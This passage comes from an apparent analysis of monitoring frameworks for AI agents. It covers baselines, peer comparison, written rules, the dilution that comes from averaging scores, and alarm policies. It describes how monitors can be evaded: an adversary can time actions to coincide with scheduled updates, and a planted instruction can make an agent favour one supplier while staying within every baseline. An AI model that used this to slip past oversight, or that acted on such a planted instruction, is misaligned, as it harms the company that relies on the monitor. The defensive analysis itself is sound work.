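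This helps most against unauthorized changes. A signature on a deployment event shows that the holder of a certain key recorded an update, not that the company wanted the resulting behavior. Even if nobody at the company intended the leniency, the rule about unexplained shifts would not fire, because the update explains the timing. It would also not fire if a supplier's software already contained malicious code when the company installed it through the normal process.

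Timing is weak evidence when updates are frequent. The draft doesn't specify how soon after an update a shift must occur to be attributed to it. If the agents receive an update every week and the monitor attributes any shift in the next three days to that update, it will misattribute about 43% of unrelated shifts. An adversary who knows the schedule can wait until the next update to act.

Some changes produce no event. Nesen and colleagues warn that a provider may change the model behind a service without notice, which leaves the customer with nothing to sign. The alarm would be useful here, though the cause might be innocent. Slow changes through an agent's memory also have no deployment date, and the rule does not cover them because it applies only to abrupt shifts.

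*MI9* (2025), another framework for monitoring agents, uses behavior to decide whether a change is legitimate. It keeps a separate baseline for each of an agent's goals and adopts a new one only when a change of goal fits a consistent pattern of behavior. It also checks for goal manipulation. This approach could recognize a new assignment that nobody recorded, but it could also accept an agent that follows a planted instruction every day, because that behavior is consistent even though nobody approved it. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of threats, lists how to distinguish legitimate adaptation from adversarial drift as an open question.

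A company could make deployment events more useful by recording the change it expects from each one. If it expects a model update to produce longer explanations but the same number of referrals, a drop in referrals would still need an explanation. After checking the new behavior, a reviewer could sign a second record accepting it as the reference.

### Combining references that disagree

The three references will often disagree, and the monitor has to combine their results into one decision. The simplest method is to average them with equal weight. In the table, each reference gives a score from 0 to 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the average reaches 0.5. The scores are invented for illustration.

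| Event | Own history | Peers | Written rule | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $4,000 payment to an unapproved supplier | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.43 |
| An agent takes over a second department's invoices | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 |
| All agents are busy at the end of the quarter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Averaging works for the quarter-end rush, where comparing the agent with its peers corrects the misleading comparison with its own past. But it raises a false alarm for the harmless new assignment and misses the clear violation. A reference with weight w can add at most w to the average, so it can trigger an alarm alone only if w is at least the threshold.

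The composite score in *From Admission to Invariants* shows this dilution. In one scenario, the simulated agent passed its work through longer and longer chains of other agents. The component that measured this reached its maximum of 1.0 by step 170, but its weight was only 25%, and the composite score ended at 0.389. That was above the test's alarm threshold of 0.20, but with a threshold of 0.40 there would have been no alarm.

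AEBA partly avoids the problem because its detection rules can raise alarms separately from the deviation score. The draft is not entirely clear on this, since its payment-agent example ends with a "composite" score that seems to merge the two. NADIR added points instead of averaging them, so normal results could not cancel out a violation. It also showed auditors which rules had contributed, which they could not have learned from a single number.

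Raising an alarm whenever behavior deviates from any one of the references avoids dilution but produces more false alarms. Suppose that, on the purchasing agents' 300 daily invoices, the false alarm rate is 2% for comparison with an agent's own history, 1% for comparison with peers and 0.1% for the written rule. If the errors are independent, there are about nine false alarms a day.

A better policy for these agents would be to raise an immediate alarm if an agent violates the rule or deviates from both its history and its peers. If the errors were independent, this would give about one false alarm every three days. Real errors overlap, because an agent with a new assignment deviates from both. If a quarter of the false alarms from an agent's history coincide with one from its peers, there would be about two false alarms a day.

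This policy would not raise an immediate alarm when a model update makes all the agents lenient, because the change shows only against their own histories. The company could put deviations from a single reference on a weekly list. That would add about 42 false alarms a week with the same overlap, or seven hours of work at ten minutes each, and about 62 with independent errors. The list should show which reference each agent deviated from, so that the reviewer knows what to check. If an agent deviates from its own history, the reviewer should look for recent changes, while an agent that deviates only from its peers may be in the wrong group.

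### Harm that stays within the baseline

Combining scores doesn't help if the behavior is normal by every reference. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect behavior that is "permanently within baseline but intrinsically malicious". Suppose a purchasing agent has favored one approved supplier over a cheaper one since its first day because of a planted instruction. Its 24-hour and 90-day baselines match, and freezing the long one would only preserve the bias. If the company made all 30 agents from the same flawed template, its peers favor the same supplier. The payments also comply with the written rule, which doesn't mention price.

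For such cases, the draft recommends checks before deployment, including signatures on an agent's add-on skills and verification of its model and software dependencies. These checks can show that the company installed what the publisher released, but not that the release was harmless. To find the bias, the company would have to test the agent's choices against known prices, or add a rule that requires a reason whenever an agent rejects a cheaper offer.
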